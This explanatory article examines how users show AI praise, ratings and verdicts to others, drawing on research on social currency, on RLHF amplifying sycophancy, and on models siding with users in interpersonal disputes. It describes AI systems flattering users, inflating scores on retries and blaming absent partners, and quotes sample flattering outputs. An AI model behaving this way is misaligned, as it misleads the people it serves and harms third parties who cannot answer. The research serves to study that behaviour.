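# AI Praise, Verdicts and Ratings That Users Show to Other People

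## What does it mean to use an AI's answer as social currency?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for judgements as well as information. They ask whether a poem is any good, who was in the wrong in an argument, or how a business plan would score out of ten. Some then show the answer to somebody else by screenshot, link, quotation or public reply. An answer that a user shows to at least one other person is a displayed output, and anyone who sees it without having asked for it is a viewer. Users are using an answer as social currency when they display it because it makes them look good or gives them standing with others.

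In an invented example, a student pastes an essay into an assistant and asks for a score out of ten. The assistant gives it a 7. She rewords the request without changing the essay, and keeps asking until the assistant gives it a 9. Then she posts a screenshot of the 9, and her friends congratulate her.

She makes a request, the assistant answers, she chooses which answer to keep and shows it to her friends, and they react. She will probably phrase her next request in whatever way produced the 9. If she pressed the thumbs-up button under the 9, the company behind the assistant may also use that click when it trains the next version.

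Only the student sees all of this. Her friends see the 9 but not the 7, because she practises selective display, showing the favourable answer and keeping back the others. The company may have a record of every answer and of her thumbs-up, but not of why she gave it, which was partly that the score would look good online. The 9 is also the best of several tries, so her friends can't treat it as an unbiased estimate of how good the essay is.

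### Looking good in front of others

The marketing scholar Jonah Berger coined "social currency" in *Contagious*. Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's magazine, quotes a short version of the idea: "We're more likely to share things that make us look better". In *What Gets Shared, and Why?*, a review of research on word of mouth, Berger (2025) equates social currency with status in the eyes of others, and adds that status benefits a person only if other people know about it. The student's 9 therefore raises her standing only once she posts it, though it may please her in private.

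Criticism can also serve as social currency. According to Berger, people tend to speak well of their own choices and experiences, which reflect on them, and more critically of other people's experiences, because the comparison makes the speaker look better. In an older experiment that Berger cites, readers judged the writers of negative reviews to be more intelligent than the writers of positive ones. By the same reasoning, an AI answer that faults a rival's argument could help its user as much as one that praises the user's own. Berger also warns that most acts of sharing have several causes. The student may post her score out of relief or to keep a conversation going, as well as to look good.

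The idea of social currency rests on an older and broader one, impression management. *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (Goffman, 1956) describes social life as a kind of theatre and studies how a person in front of others "guides and controls the impression they form of him". It observes that people who present a product to others tend to show only the finished thing and hide how they made it, whether that took long drudgery or hardly any effort. The essay score fits this observation closely, because the discarded 7 is part of the process that stays hidden.

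People who post an AI's answers can also take as long as they like to choose which ones to show. Berger and a colleague, Raghuram Iyengar, paired 178 college students for short conversations about products, some face to face and some by instant message. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who wrote chose more interesting products to talk about, and that speakers did the same when the experimenters made them pause before talking.

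Goffman noted that observers pay special attention to whatever the performer cannot easily manipulate, and use it to check the rest. A passage in New Learning Online's *Goffman on the Presentation of Self* adds that a performer who knows which signs the audience trusts can try to exploit them, which begins an "information game" of concealment and discovery. Much of the appeal of an AI score is probably that it looks like a sign the student can't control, because a machine produced it, even though she kept asking until she liked the result.

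Psychologists later gave the idea a standard definition. In *Impression Management*, Leary and Kowalski (1990) define it as the process by which people try to control the impressions others form of them, and distinguish the motivation to make an impression from the construction of a particular one. They object to extending the term to the impressions people form of themselves, because different pressures shape private self-regard and public image. Berger is less strict and allows that someone may share a thing partly to see herself in a certain light. The stricter usage is more helpful for AI answers because it isolates the display motive, the part of a user's liking for an answer that comes from its use in front of others. One test for this motive is whether the student would have kept asking if nobody else were ever going to see the score.

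### Praise through a spokesman

She could have skipped the assistant and told her friends that the essay was excellent, but that would have gone badly because people dislike those who promote themselves. Yet someone who wants a job or a contract has to make her competence known.

Pfeffer, Fong, Cialdini and Portnoy tested a way out of this dilemma in three experiments, which Rigoglioso (2006) described for Stanford's business school. In one, university students read an interview transcript, believing they were helping to choose a new director of student affairs. Some read a version in which the applicant answered the questions, and others read one in which a recruiter hired by the applicant answered them in identical words. Students who read the recruiter's version found the applicant more likeable and competent and recommended a higher salary. They also said they would do more to help the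 applicant, such as handing out surveys or working unpaid on a project.

The other two experiments put participants in the role of a senior book editor. First they read excerpts from a negotiation over an advance, with either the author or an agent speaking the same lines, and again they liked the author better when the agent spoke. Then the researchers switched to video and showed the author next to the agent, to make it obvious that the two were working together. Participants still liked the author better when the agent spoke. Pfeffer took this to mean that people give little weight to the speaker's motive even when it is obvious.

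In *Bragging through an Intermediary*, Scopelliti, Vosgerau and Loewenstein (2018) asked 190 people to imagine a Facebook post about a contact's volunteer work abroad, written either by the contact or by someone who tagged them. The self-written post made readers more annoyed and less happy for the volunteer, but no more envious. In a further experiment with 199 people, some readers learned that the writer was romantically interested in the volunteer or hoped for a job at the volunteer's company. Knowing this did not change how they felt about the volunteer.

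Participants in these studies mostly imagined a situation and reported what they felt or would do, so the size of the effect in real life remains uncertain. The direction of the effect is consistent, and it does not depend on a neutral speaker. If praise from paid agents and hopeful job-seekers can make a person look better, praise from an AI assistant known for flattery might too. However, both teams studied human spokesmen who did the talking themselves. The student chooses to post her own 9, so her friends may see the post as boasting even though the judgement isn't hers, and that alone could remove part of the protection a spokesman gives.

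An assistant looks more independent than a hired agent because it has no relatives to favour and isn't seeking a job from the student. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites work by Vicente and colleagues, in which participants in medical decision scenarios called AI systems "objective, secure and impartial" even when the systems reproduced biases from their training data. The article adds that stylistic habits such as an encyclopedic tone and frequent references to "studies" strengthen this impression. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that people may prefer an AI wherever impartiality is critical, and mentions that Albania's government claimed to have appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement to help fight corruption.

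But an assistant can have no personal interests and still depend on the person who asks. The student writes the prompt, so she decides what the assistant learns about the essay and whether to mention that she is nervous or that a teacher hated the draft. She can also freely discard an answer. In the survey behind *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), one member of the public welcomed AI's neutral position but objected that it "is only able to access information that is provided to it"; another thought it too easy to manipulate.

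A human spokesman also risks looking bad. When Scopelliti and colleagues asked 601 people about a scene of public praise, the person who gave the praise made a worse impression than the person who received it, and the worst when praising someone of higher status. That risk gives people some reason to hold back. A teacher who gave a 7 on Monday would not give a 9 on Tuesday just because the pupil asked again, or would at least feel foolish doing so. The assistant faces no such risk within the conversation. If many viewers come to discount AI praise, that will hurt the assistant's maker and other users who received honest 9s.

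### Praise, ratings and verdicts

How much harm a 9 given too easily can do depends on what kind of claim it is. Praise attributes a good quality to a person or a piece of work, such as a distinctive voice to an essay. It commits the assistant to very little, since praise of one essay implies nothing about the next. It mainly affects the user, who may overrate the work, and viewers who take the compliment at face value.

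A rating implies more, because a score of 9 out of 10 suggests that most other essays would score lower and that this one would get about the same score tomorrow. The student's scores changed when she retried, so the second implication is false. Because a rating implies a comparison, it also affects people outside the conversation, such as other applicants whose essays an admissions reader will compare with hers.

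A verdict is an AI's statement about who is right in a dispute or whether a claim is correct. When two people have quarrelled, a verdict for one usually goes against the other, who may not have told the assistant anything. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* discusses AI arbitration of business disputes, which is attractive partly because both parties can accept the same arbiter. When one person shows the other a screenshot of a verdict, the other has not agreed to that arbiter, even if the verdict is fairly worded. A single answer can combine praise, a rating and a verdict by telling a user that she wrote a generous message, that it deserves a 9, and that her sister was out of line.

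Viewers may not trust these claims equally. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) summarises research which found that people generally accept AI more readily for calculation and prediction than for moral evaluation. If this holds, viewers may trust a rating more than they should because it looks like a calculation. There is no agreed unit of essay quality, and the assistant may not have measured anything.

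### How ratings by people can produce flattery

The student's thumbs-up can have effects well beyond her circle of friends. Companies first train a base model to predict text, using a vast body of writing. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant, partly with preference data, which are records of which answers people liked or chose. Typically, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will like an answer. It then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

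Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens if the people who choose lean slightly towards agreement. The usual way of turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Only the difference between the answers' scores matters. Suppose no rater has more than a mild taste for flattery, and raters pick an answer that gives the essay a 9 over one that gives it a deserved 7 six times in ten. The answer with the 9 then scores about 0.41 higher. In the idealised version of the training step, the new assistant gives each answer with its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the company pushes for high scores, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the old assistant gave the two answers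 equally often, the new one gives the 9 in 60 per cent of answers when β is 1 and in 88 per cent when β is 5.

The result is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for cases that call for correction or resistance, and treats validating a correct claim as good service. If the essay deserved a 9, then the 7 was the mistake and the 9 was not sycophantic.

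Training can also make flattery rarer. Shapira and colleagues show that the effect depends on the average of the log-odds across comparisons, not on how many comparisons the flattering answer wins. If flattery wins 55 per cent of the votes in each of nine comparisons but only 10 per cent in a tenth, where it was grotesque, the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins, and training would push flattery down. They then tested real reward models on many factual questions in which the user had suggested a mistake, using 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. For those questions, drawing more candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest score made agreement with the mistake more common, while for the others it made agreement rarer. Engineers call this procedure best-of-N, and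 the student did the same by hand, selecting according to her own wishes instead of a reward model's score.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that some raters favour agreement because it seems kinder, and others because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that this tendency is strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, as the student does.

Preference data only partly support this account. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an automated grader to compare chosen and rejected answers in three public datasets. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices released by the AI company Anthropic, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 24.9 per cent of the time, with ties making up the rest. The gap was a little smaller in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and only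 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable answers was also in cases where agreement was appropriate. The results were more troubling for false claims about moral and interpersonal matters, which people often quarrel about. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly against it. Arena voters are ordinary users, so this result fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own requests, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle it.

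Ratings don't explain all of the behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small open models, from base model to finished release, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer that someone endorsed in the prompt, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models largely kept a correct answer when the user objected with only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained version gave way more often than its base. The student could have exploited either weakness, by saying at the start that she thought the essay was worth a 9 or by objecting after it got a 7. An essay score has no answer key, so it may well be easier to shift than the answers in these tests.

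## What do people show, and how common is it?

The invented student showed a score for her essay. Many of the shared outputs that made news in 2025 and 2026 were instead portraits, in which an assistant describes the user based on earlier conversations. People also show verdicts on private quarrels. On X, they can have the chatbot Grok reply in public, so they don't need a screenshot.

### Portraits on request

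In *ChatGPT Knows Your IQ*, an undated post on a site for programmers, Besworks tried a prompt from Reddit. The prompt tells ChatGPT to act as "a veteran psychometrician", "estimate my IQ, 3 strengths, 2 growth areas" from past exchanges, and add an "inspiring close". ChatGPT put the IQ between 135 and 145 and wrote near the end that "The world needs more minds like yours". It also listed weaknesses that would not be embarrassing to share, saying that Besworks was too much of a perfectionist to delegate and pushed boundaries too fast.

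Psychologists usually scale IQ so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation 15. About one person in 100 therefore reaches 135, and about one in 740 reaches 145. A commenter under the post objected that he had got the same response, and so had his girlfriend, who used ChatGPT only to find recipes. Besworks doubted this, and one comment proves little, but it suggests checking how many people who try the prompt get such high scores. If most of them land in the top one per cent, the estimate must be wrong for nearly all of them. Someone whose friends all post their results can check this, but a single screenshot isn't enough.

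Other users ask for insults. On 4 December 2026, *ChatGPT Roast Trend* (Kumar, 2026) described people asking ChatGPT to roast them, or mock them for fun, based on their previous conversations, and then posting screenshots of the results. *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt* (Caswell, 2026) had already called the joke viral on 6 June.

The undated web page *The group chat where your AI talks behind your back* gives a similar prompt, which tells ChatGPT to use what it knows about the user to "expose a hidden WhatsApp group chat where AI models talk behind my back". In a real result on the page, translated from Turkish, the imaginary chatbots complain that a man who wants to retire has just planned AI infrastructure abroad and a Japanese village. One of them jokes, "Even his hobbies are mature enough for a Series A round" (an early stage of start-up funding). He can safely show this to colleagues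 because it mocks him for being too ambitious, and he also gets credit for taking a joke. People would probably keep a roast about debts or a failing marriage private.

In October 2026, users falsely told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and took screenshots of its goodbyes. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a widely shared reply that looked back on a pregnancy, a newborn's sleep logs and some abandoned recipes, and ended, "If you ever redownload me, I'll be here waiting. Love you, friend." According to the article, one repost on X passed 14 million views.

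The influencer Alexandra Cross brought the trend to a wider audience with a video of her own farewell to ChatGPT, which she later called a joke. IBTimes UK's *Alexandra Cross' 'Goodbye to ChatGPT' Goes Viral* (2026) reports that some viewers took it for a cry for help from an isolated person. Showing off an assistant's affection can therefore also hurt a user's reputation.

Unlike an IQ estimate based on months of private chats, a score for a selfie, an essay or a business idea doesn't require the assistant to remember the user, because she includes what she wants judged in the request. She can also publish that material with the score, so the student's friends could read her essay and disagree with the 9. People who see an IQ estimate can't read the chats behind it.

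### How an assistant builds a portrait

ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, which are short notes about a user, and on her past chats. When she asks for a roast, the software adds material from these sources to the model's input. The model uses this material to write whatever she requested, so the same notes can be used for a tribute or an insult.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 regular ChatGPT users who had donated their records to research and had at least 100 conversations each. ChatGPT had saved most of these memories unasked, and only 4 per cent followed a message with a request such as "remember" or "note that". Of all the memories, 52 per cent contained psychological information such as a wish, a belief or an emotion. One example is a note that the user has "a fear of failure, particularly related to making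 major career decisions". ChatGPT could use that note to joke about the user's dithering in a roast or to praise their prudence in an admiring portrait.

Two journalists who tried the roast in June 2026 felt that it described them accurately. Caswell thought it had exposed the source of her self-doubt, and Schwartz (2026), in *I tried asking ChatGPT to roast me*, wrote that it "immediately found my weak spots". One reason may be that ChatGPT repeats what users have told it. In the study of memories, Dash and colleagues judged that 84 per cent of the notes rested directly on what the user had said, so a portrait built from them will mostly contain true details. Users who never asked ChatGPT to remember a detail may have forgotten mentioning it, and so mistake its repetition for insight. People also tend to accept vague, flattering descriptions as specifically true of themselves, which psychologists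 call the Barnum effect. For example, Besworks's reply listed "Purpose-Driven Curiosity" as a strength, which would suit almost anyone who programs for pleasure.

An AI's portrait of a user can contain true details and still misjudge the person overall. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested how well language models could predict people's scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire from conversations about their lives. On the item "is reserved", the best model's predictions correlated with the real scores at only 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Those models are older than the ones people now ask for roasts, and a year of chats contains far more material than an interview, so current portraits may be better. But the chats are also an unrepresentative sample of a person's life. Someone who consults ChatGPT about every setback and never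 about a good day will look more troubled in her portrait than she does to her friends.

### A recap fit for posting

OpenAI turned the portrait into a product on 22 December 2025 with "Your Year with ChatGPT", which resembles Spotify Wrapped, the music service's annual summary of each listener's habits. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by the technology site Thurrott, users needed a free, Plus or Pro account in the US, the UK, Canada, New Zealand or Australia, both kinds of memory switched on, and enough conversations during the year. eWEEK's *OpenAI Debuts Personalized Year-in-Review ChatGPT Experience for Users* (2025) reported that most users had both memory settings on by default, and described Reddit communities "flooded" with people's results.

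ChatGPT's year-end recap gave each user statistics, a poem, an image, an award and an archetype. The reviewer in Android Authority's *ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel a bit ashamed* (2025) won the award "Most Likely to Turn a Phone Plan into a Philosophy". The reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list* was a "Navigator" who had sent more than 8,000 messages that year and was among the first 0.7 per cent of people to use ChatGPT.

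ChatGPT's recaps are easy to post. An award fits on one screen and makes sense to people who know nothing about the chats behind it, and friends can compare archetypes. Every posted recap also advertises ChatGPT. The usage ranks are better grounded than an IQ estimate, because OpenAI can count messages and knows when each account began. But they measure how early or how heavily someone used ChatGPT, which viewers may mistake for skill.

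Users still chose what to show, even when a company had written the whole description of them. Android Authority's reviewer told readers they were in the top 1 per cent for messages sent but did not give the number, to "maintain the little self-respect remaining here".

No official 2026 edition of ChatGPT's year-end recap had been reported by 6 December 2026, but the first edition came out on 22 December, so a second may come out at the same time of year. Some users were not waiting for it. In Turkey, TGRT Haber's *CHATGPT özeti için Spotify Wrapped promptu girerek 2026 yılına göz atın* (2026) described a prompt for a recap of the year's chats, covering the user's interests, frequent topics, personal goals and turning points.

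### Screenshots and share links

People have mostly shared roasts and farewells as screenshots. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (2026) lists reasons for posting screenshots of social media posts, such as moving them to another platform, keeping evidence of deleted posts, making a joke and adding commentary. Moving content matters even more for AI answers, since nobody else can see a private chat until the user shares it. A screenshot also lets the user crop out the request that produced the answer.

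A share link instead creates a web page with the chat on it. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), researchers asked ChatGPT users whether they knew that anyone with such a link could view and continue the conversation. More recent pages include settings for previews on social media. One that a user shared from ChatGPT (2026) on 26 November has a preview image and the caption "Here's a chat someone thought you'd want to see". It also has a "noindex" tag, which is a request for search engines to leave the page out of their results.

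The tag matters because shared links have exposed more than users intended. In the summer of 2025, conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT and Grok appeared in Google searches. ChatGPT users had ticked a box to make the chat discoverable, though some may not have understood what that meant, and OpenAI soon withdrew the option. A page that search engines ignore can still be found. *ShareChat* (2025), for example, collected public links from five chatbot platforms by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages.

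Meta's AI app, released in April 2025, had a Discover feed where strangers could browse conversations that users had shared. Martin's *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* cites Wired's reporting that the feed contained medical information, home addresses and details of pending court cases. Meta later added a pop-up asking users to confirm that they wanted to publish. In Martin's survey of AI users, 53 per cent did not know that prompts could become public this way, and 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about others seeing theirs. Users may not have meant strangers to see their chats, so a public chat is weak evidence that its user wanted to display it.

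### How many people do it?

We can't tell from view counts how often users show AI answers to other people. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users, so the 14 million views of the farewell repost come to about one view for every 86 users. But all of those views were of one account's post, and some people will have watched it more than once. View counts also leave out users who show an answer in person, such as by passing a phone across the table to a friend.

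Counts of public posts come a little closer to measuring how many people show AI answers to others. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) used software to find ChatGPT screenshots on Twitter and extract their text, which yielded 507,714 interactions. People were evidently sharing answers on a large scale early on, but a few enthusiasts may have posted many of them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) also counts users. Its sample from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT contains 137,154 posts by 89,346 users between December 2022 and November 2025. Many of those posts asked for help or complained about the product, so the user count doesn't show how many people shared an answer.

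Posts are also a poor guide to what people do with ChatGPT because they reflect what Dai and colleagues call "worth posting about". At least 30.5 per cent of the complaints they found about GPT-5 in the week after its release in August 2025 involved emotional engagement with ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own count, 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT messages were about companionship or social and emotional issues. Viral portraits may be just as unrepresentative of what people show one another. In *Trust No Bot* (2024), the chats that users shared through a tool called ShareGPT were mostly explanations, look-ups and code.

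Studies of usage are much larger, but neither of the two described here records whether anyone showed an answer to someone else. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice is now the largest category in OpenAI's data, at 28.1 per cent of requests, though that category covers much besides advice about the user's own life. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that an opt-in panel of Americans shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. Health came up in 22 per cent of them, and emotional support made up a fifth of those, or roughly 4 per cent of all conversations. These figures give a rough idea of how often people bring personal matters to an assistant.

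No survey seems to have asked people whether they show AI praise, verdicts or ratings to others. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) asked American AI users about seven personal purposes, including advice on relationships and relief from loneliness, and found that 27 per cent of US adults had used AI for at least one. Showing the answer to others was not among the seven. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports the nearest result, that close to half of its respondents had sent someone a message written or edited by AI in the past two weeks. This is almost the opposite of showing people an AI's verdict, because the sender may well hope that nobody notices the AI, while a student who shows her friends a 9 needs them to know that an AI gave it.

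Users' own records may already contain part of the answer. Dash and colleagues mention that the files ChatGPT users can download and donate to researchers include a list of the conversations they have shared. Counting those entries would show how many regular users create links and how often, though it would miss every screenshot.

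## What happens when an AI verdict is used in a private quarrel?

People who show an AI verdict to a partner during an argument leave no public post to count, so most known cases come from journalists, therapists and small interview studies. Harrison Dupré's *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages as Spouses Use AI* (2025) describes more than a dozen people who blamed chatbots for helping to end a marriage or long relationship. In a recording from one of these marriages, two wives are in a car with their young children. The driver describes their problems to ChatGPT's voice mode in leading terms and asks for an analysis as if "a million therapists" would weigh in. ChatGPT replies aloud that most marriage therapists would probably find the behaviour she describes unfair and emotionally harmful. The driver says "See?" after ChatGPT also calls it "avoidance through boundaries" that the passenger had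 asked not to fight in front of the children.

Other people heard the verdict from their partner or received it in writing. One man's partner told him that, according to ChatGPT, he was not supportive. A woman received "pages and pages" of AI text from her husband, much of it rebutting what she had told him. She asked him to put his view in his own words, since he could produce 30 pages in a moment and she had no way to answer them. Another woman's husband quoted ChatGPT in couples counselling after the counsellor challenged him, and refused to go back.

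All of these people had AI used against them and nearly all were divorcing, so their accounts are one-sided too. Harrison Dupré concedes that some of the relationships may really have been bad, in which case advice to leave may have been sound.

*I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study with young adults in the US, includes a rare account from someone who shows AI verdicts to other people. He explains that ChatGPT's agreement makes him more confident when he confronts somebody, and that he then offers to ask the chatbot in front of them. On another occasion, ChatGPT told him he was in the wrong, and he apologised.

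The psychologist Lisa Rowbottom says in CTV News' *Why you shouldn't turn to AI during a spousal argument* (2026) that she sees more people turning to AI during arguments with their partners. *A párkapcsolatokban és a magyar pszichológiai rendelőkben is komoly kríziseket okozhat* (Szabó, 2026) reports similar observations from couples therapists in Hungary, where some people ask ChatGPT to confirm that they are right.

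According to an internal OpenAI document, about 15 per cent of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems. Faisal (2026) reports these figures in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, based on a New York Times article. About 7 per cent of all conversations therefore seek advice on interpersonal problems, but this figure doesn't measure how many of these users showed the answer to the other party.

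### Why the verdict leans towards the person who asks

Suppose the student from the essay example quarrels with her sister, who left the student's birthday dinner after an hour. She tells the assistant that her sister left early but leaves out that she herself had moved the dinner at two days' notice, perhaps because it didn't seem important. She also doesn't know that her sister had to start work at five the next morning, so she can't mention it. The assistant may reason well from what it has been told and still reach the wrong verdict.

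A user's question can also presuppose the verdict. If she asks "Why is my sister so selfish?", an assistant that lists possible reasons has accepted that the sister is selfish.

A friend who knew both sisters might object that this didn't sound like the student's sister, or call her. The assistant has only the student's description of her, and the sister can't correct an answer she doesn't know about. One participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* wanted AI to stop making the absent person look like a villain. According to InternetUA's *ШІ замінює друзів і психологів у вирішенні сімейних конфліктів* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude sometimes called users' partners toxic or narcissistic, and has since adjusted it to stay neutral more often. OpenAI has brought in mental-health specialists to check ChatGPT's answers to difficult personal questions.

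Training can add a further push if the people who rate answers prefer agreement in interpersonal matters, as the Chatbot Arena voters did.

Researchers can separate this last influence from the effect of missing facts by showing strangers the same one-sided account. If the strangers still find its writer at fault, one-sidedness alone doesn't explain why a model would clear her.

### How often models take the user's side

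*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human verdicts on posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose top comment said the writer was in the wrong, and asked 11 models to judge the same posts. On average, the models cleared the writer 51 per cent of the time.

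Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted the paper as a preprint in October 2025, with the same title and a longer appendix, and it appeared in Science in March 2026. One of its examples is a post by someone who found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. The human commenter replied that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

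The 51 per cent is hard to interpret because the forum had condemned the writer of every post in the test, so a model that answered at random would have cleared about half of them. A second test is more informative because it compared models with people on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. Among answers that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned, people approved in 39 per cent and the models in 87 per cent on average. The lowest rate for any model was 77 per cent, from a small Mistral model.

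Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", which sounds like one and a half times as often. The preprint's appendix shows that the figure is in percentage points. In one test, the models approved 87 per cent of the time and people 39 per cent, which is a gap of 48 points but more than twice as often. The 49 appears to be the average of this 48, the 51 from the Reddit posts and a 47 from a third test, in which the models responded to 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible acts. If so, it is not purely a comparison with humans, because the third test had no human answers.

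The 48-point gap describes only some of the models' answers. GPT-4o sorted the answers, and the researchers set aside those that approved only tacitly or took no position, because human checkers could not reliably tell these two kinds apart. This excluded 57 to 86 per cent of answers to the advice requests, depending on the model, and 68 per cent of the human answers. A list of reasons why the student's sister is selfish would probably be excluded too. Open approval still made up a larger share of all answers for most of the models than for people, but for two of the smaller models the share was about the same as for people or lower.

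The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Companies have since released several newer generations, which may take the user's side more often or less often.

### What a favourable verdict does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The forum had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. In one post, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. The news reaches his brother's wife, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and she cries for the rest of the holiday. Participants read a reply that either backed the man or told him he was wrong.

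In the third experiment, each participant recalled a real conflict, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to regard the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. When the researchers fed the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed the users' actions about as often as the version instructed to approve.

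Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table gives the difference between people who got the flattering answers and those who got the critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
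| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

All six differences were statistically significant, and making the tone friendlier or more machine-like did not change them. The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had a view of what had happened. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read the flattering one.

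People also rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they trusted the AI's competence 6 to 8 per cent more and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and they were 13 per cent more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

Willingness to repair may have dropped because the flattering chatbot rarely brought up the other side. In the live chats, fewer than 10 per cent of its messages invited the user to consider the other person's view. The critical version did this much more often.

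These results include no neutral answer for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers found that people often read neutral answers as approval anyway. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to separating the two, because it compares a flattering AI with one that presents several perspectives without taking sides and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user.

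In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose fairly mild conflicts in which either party might have a case, and the chatbot took its assigned side whatever the user told it. Some people it backed were probably right, and some it condemned may have planned apologies they did not owe. The researchers also asked about intentions straight after the chat and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

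### Flattery that looks impartial

The preprint covered only the first and third experiments, with 1,604 people, and put the gap between models and humans at 50 per cent. The experiment that Cheng and colleagues added for the Science version is the most relevant to verdicts shown to other people. All participants read AI-written replies, but half were told that a person had written them. That half trusted the replies more and rated them higher, so people did not simply defer to a machine. Flattery affected participants' judgement of the conflict about equally, whether they thought the writer was a person or an AI.

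How objective the adviser seemed mattered more. Flattery made participants feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and both effects were stronger in those who saw the adviser as more objective, whether they thought it was a person or an AI.

In Science, Cheng and colleagues write that participants "frequently" described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The figures in their preprint are lower than that suggests. Participants remarked that the AI was objective or unbiased in 7 per cent of written reflections on the flattering AI and 8 per cent of those on the critical one. The reflections were open-ended, so more people may have thought so without writing it down. More important than the size of these figures is their similarity, since a chatbot told to take the user's side struck people as impartial about as often as one told to condemn them.

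The belief that the assistant is impartial also makes its verdict worth showing. The young man who offers to consult ChatGPT in front of others could insist that he is right, but that would be one person's word against another's. ChatGPT's agreement looks like a second opinion, even though it may rest entirely on his account, which would make it weak evidence of who was right.

### The person who sees the verdict

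These experiments studied the person who asked the AI. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how people react when their partner shows them an AI verdict.

The closest evidence is in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026), which gathered 131 posts, videos and articles about AI in romantic communication, 26 of them from partners on the receiving end. Many of these partners were upset that AI had written an apology or a love note, which is a different complaint from being given an AI's verdict. But one man, whose girlfriend kept consulting ChatGPT about their relationship, felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" during arguments. Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", so they probably found more unhappy partners than a random sample would contain. They also note that evidence in this field tends to come from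 the partner who consults the AI.

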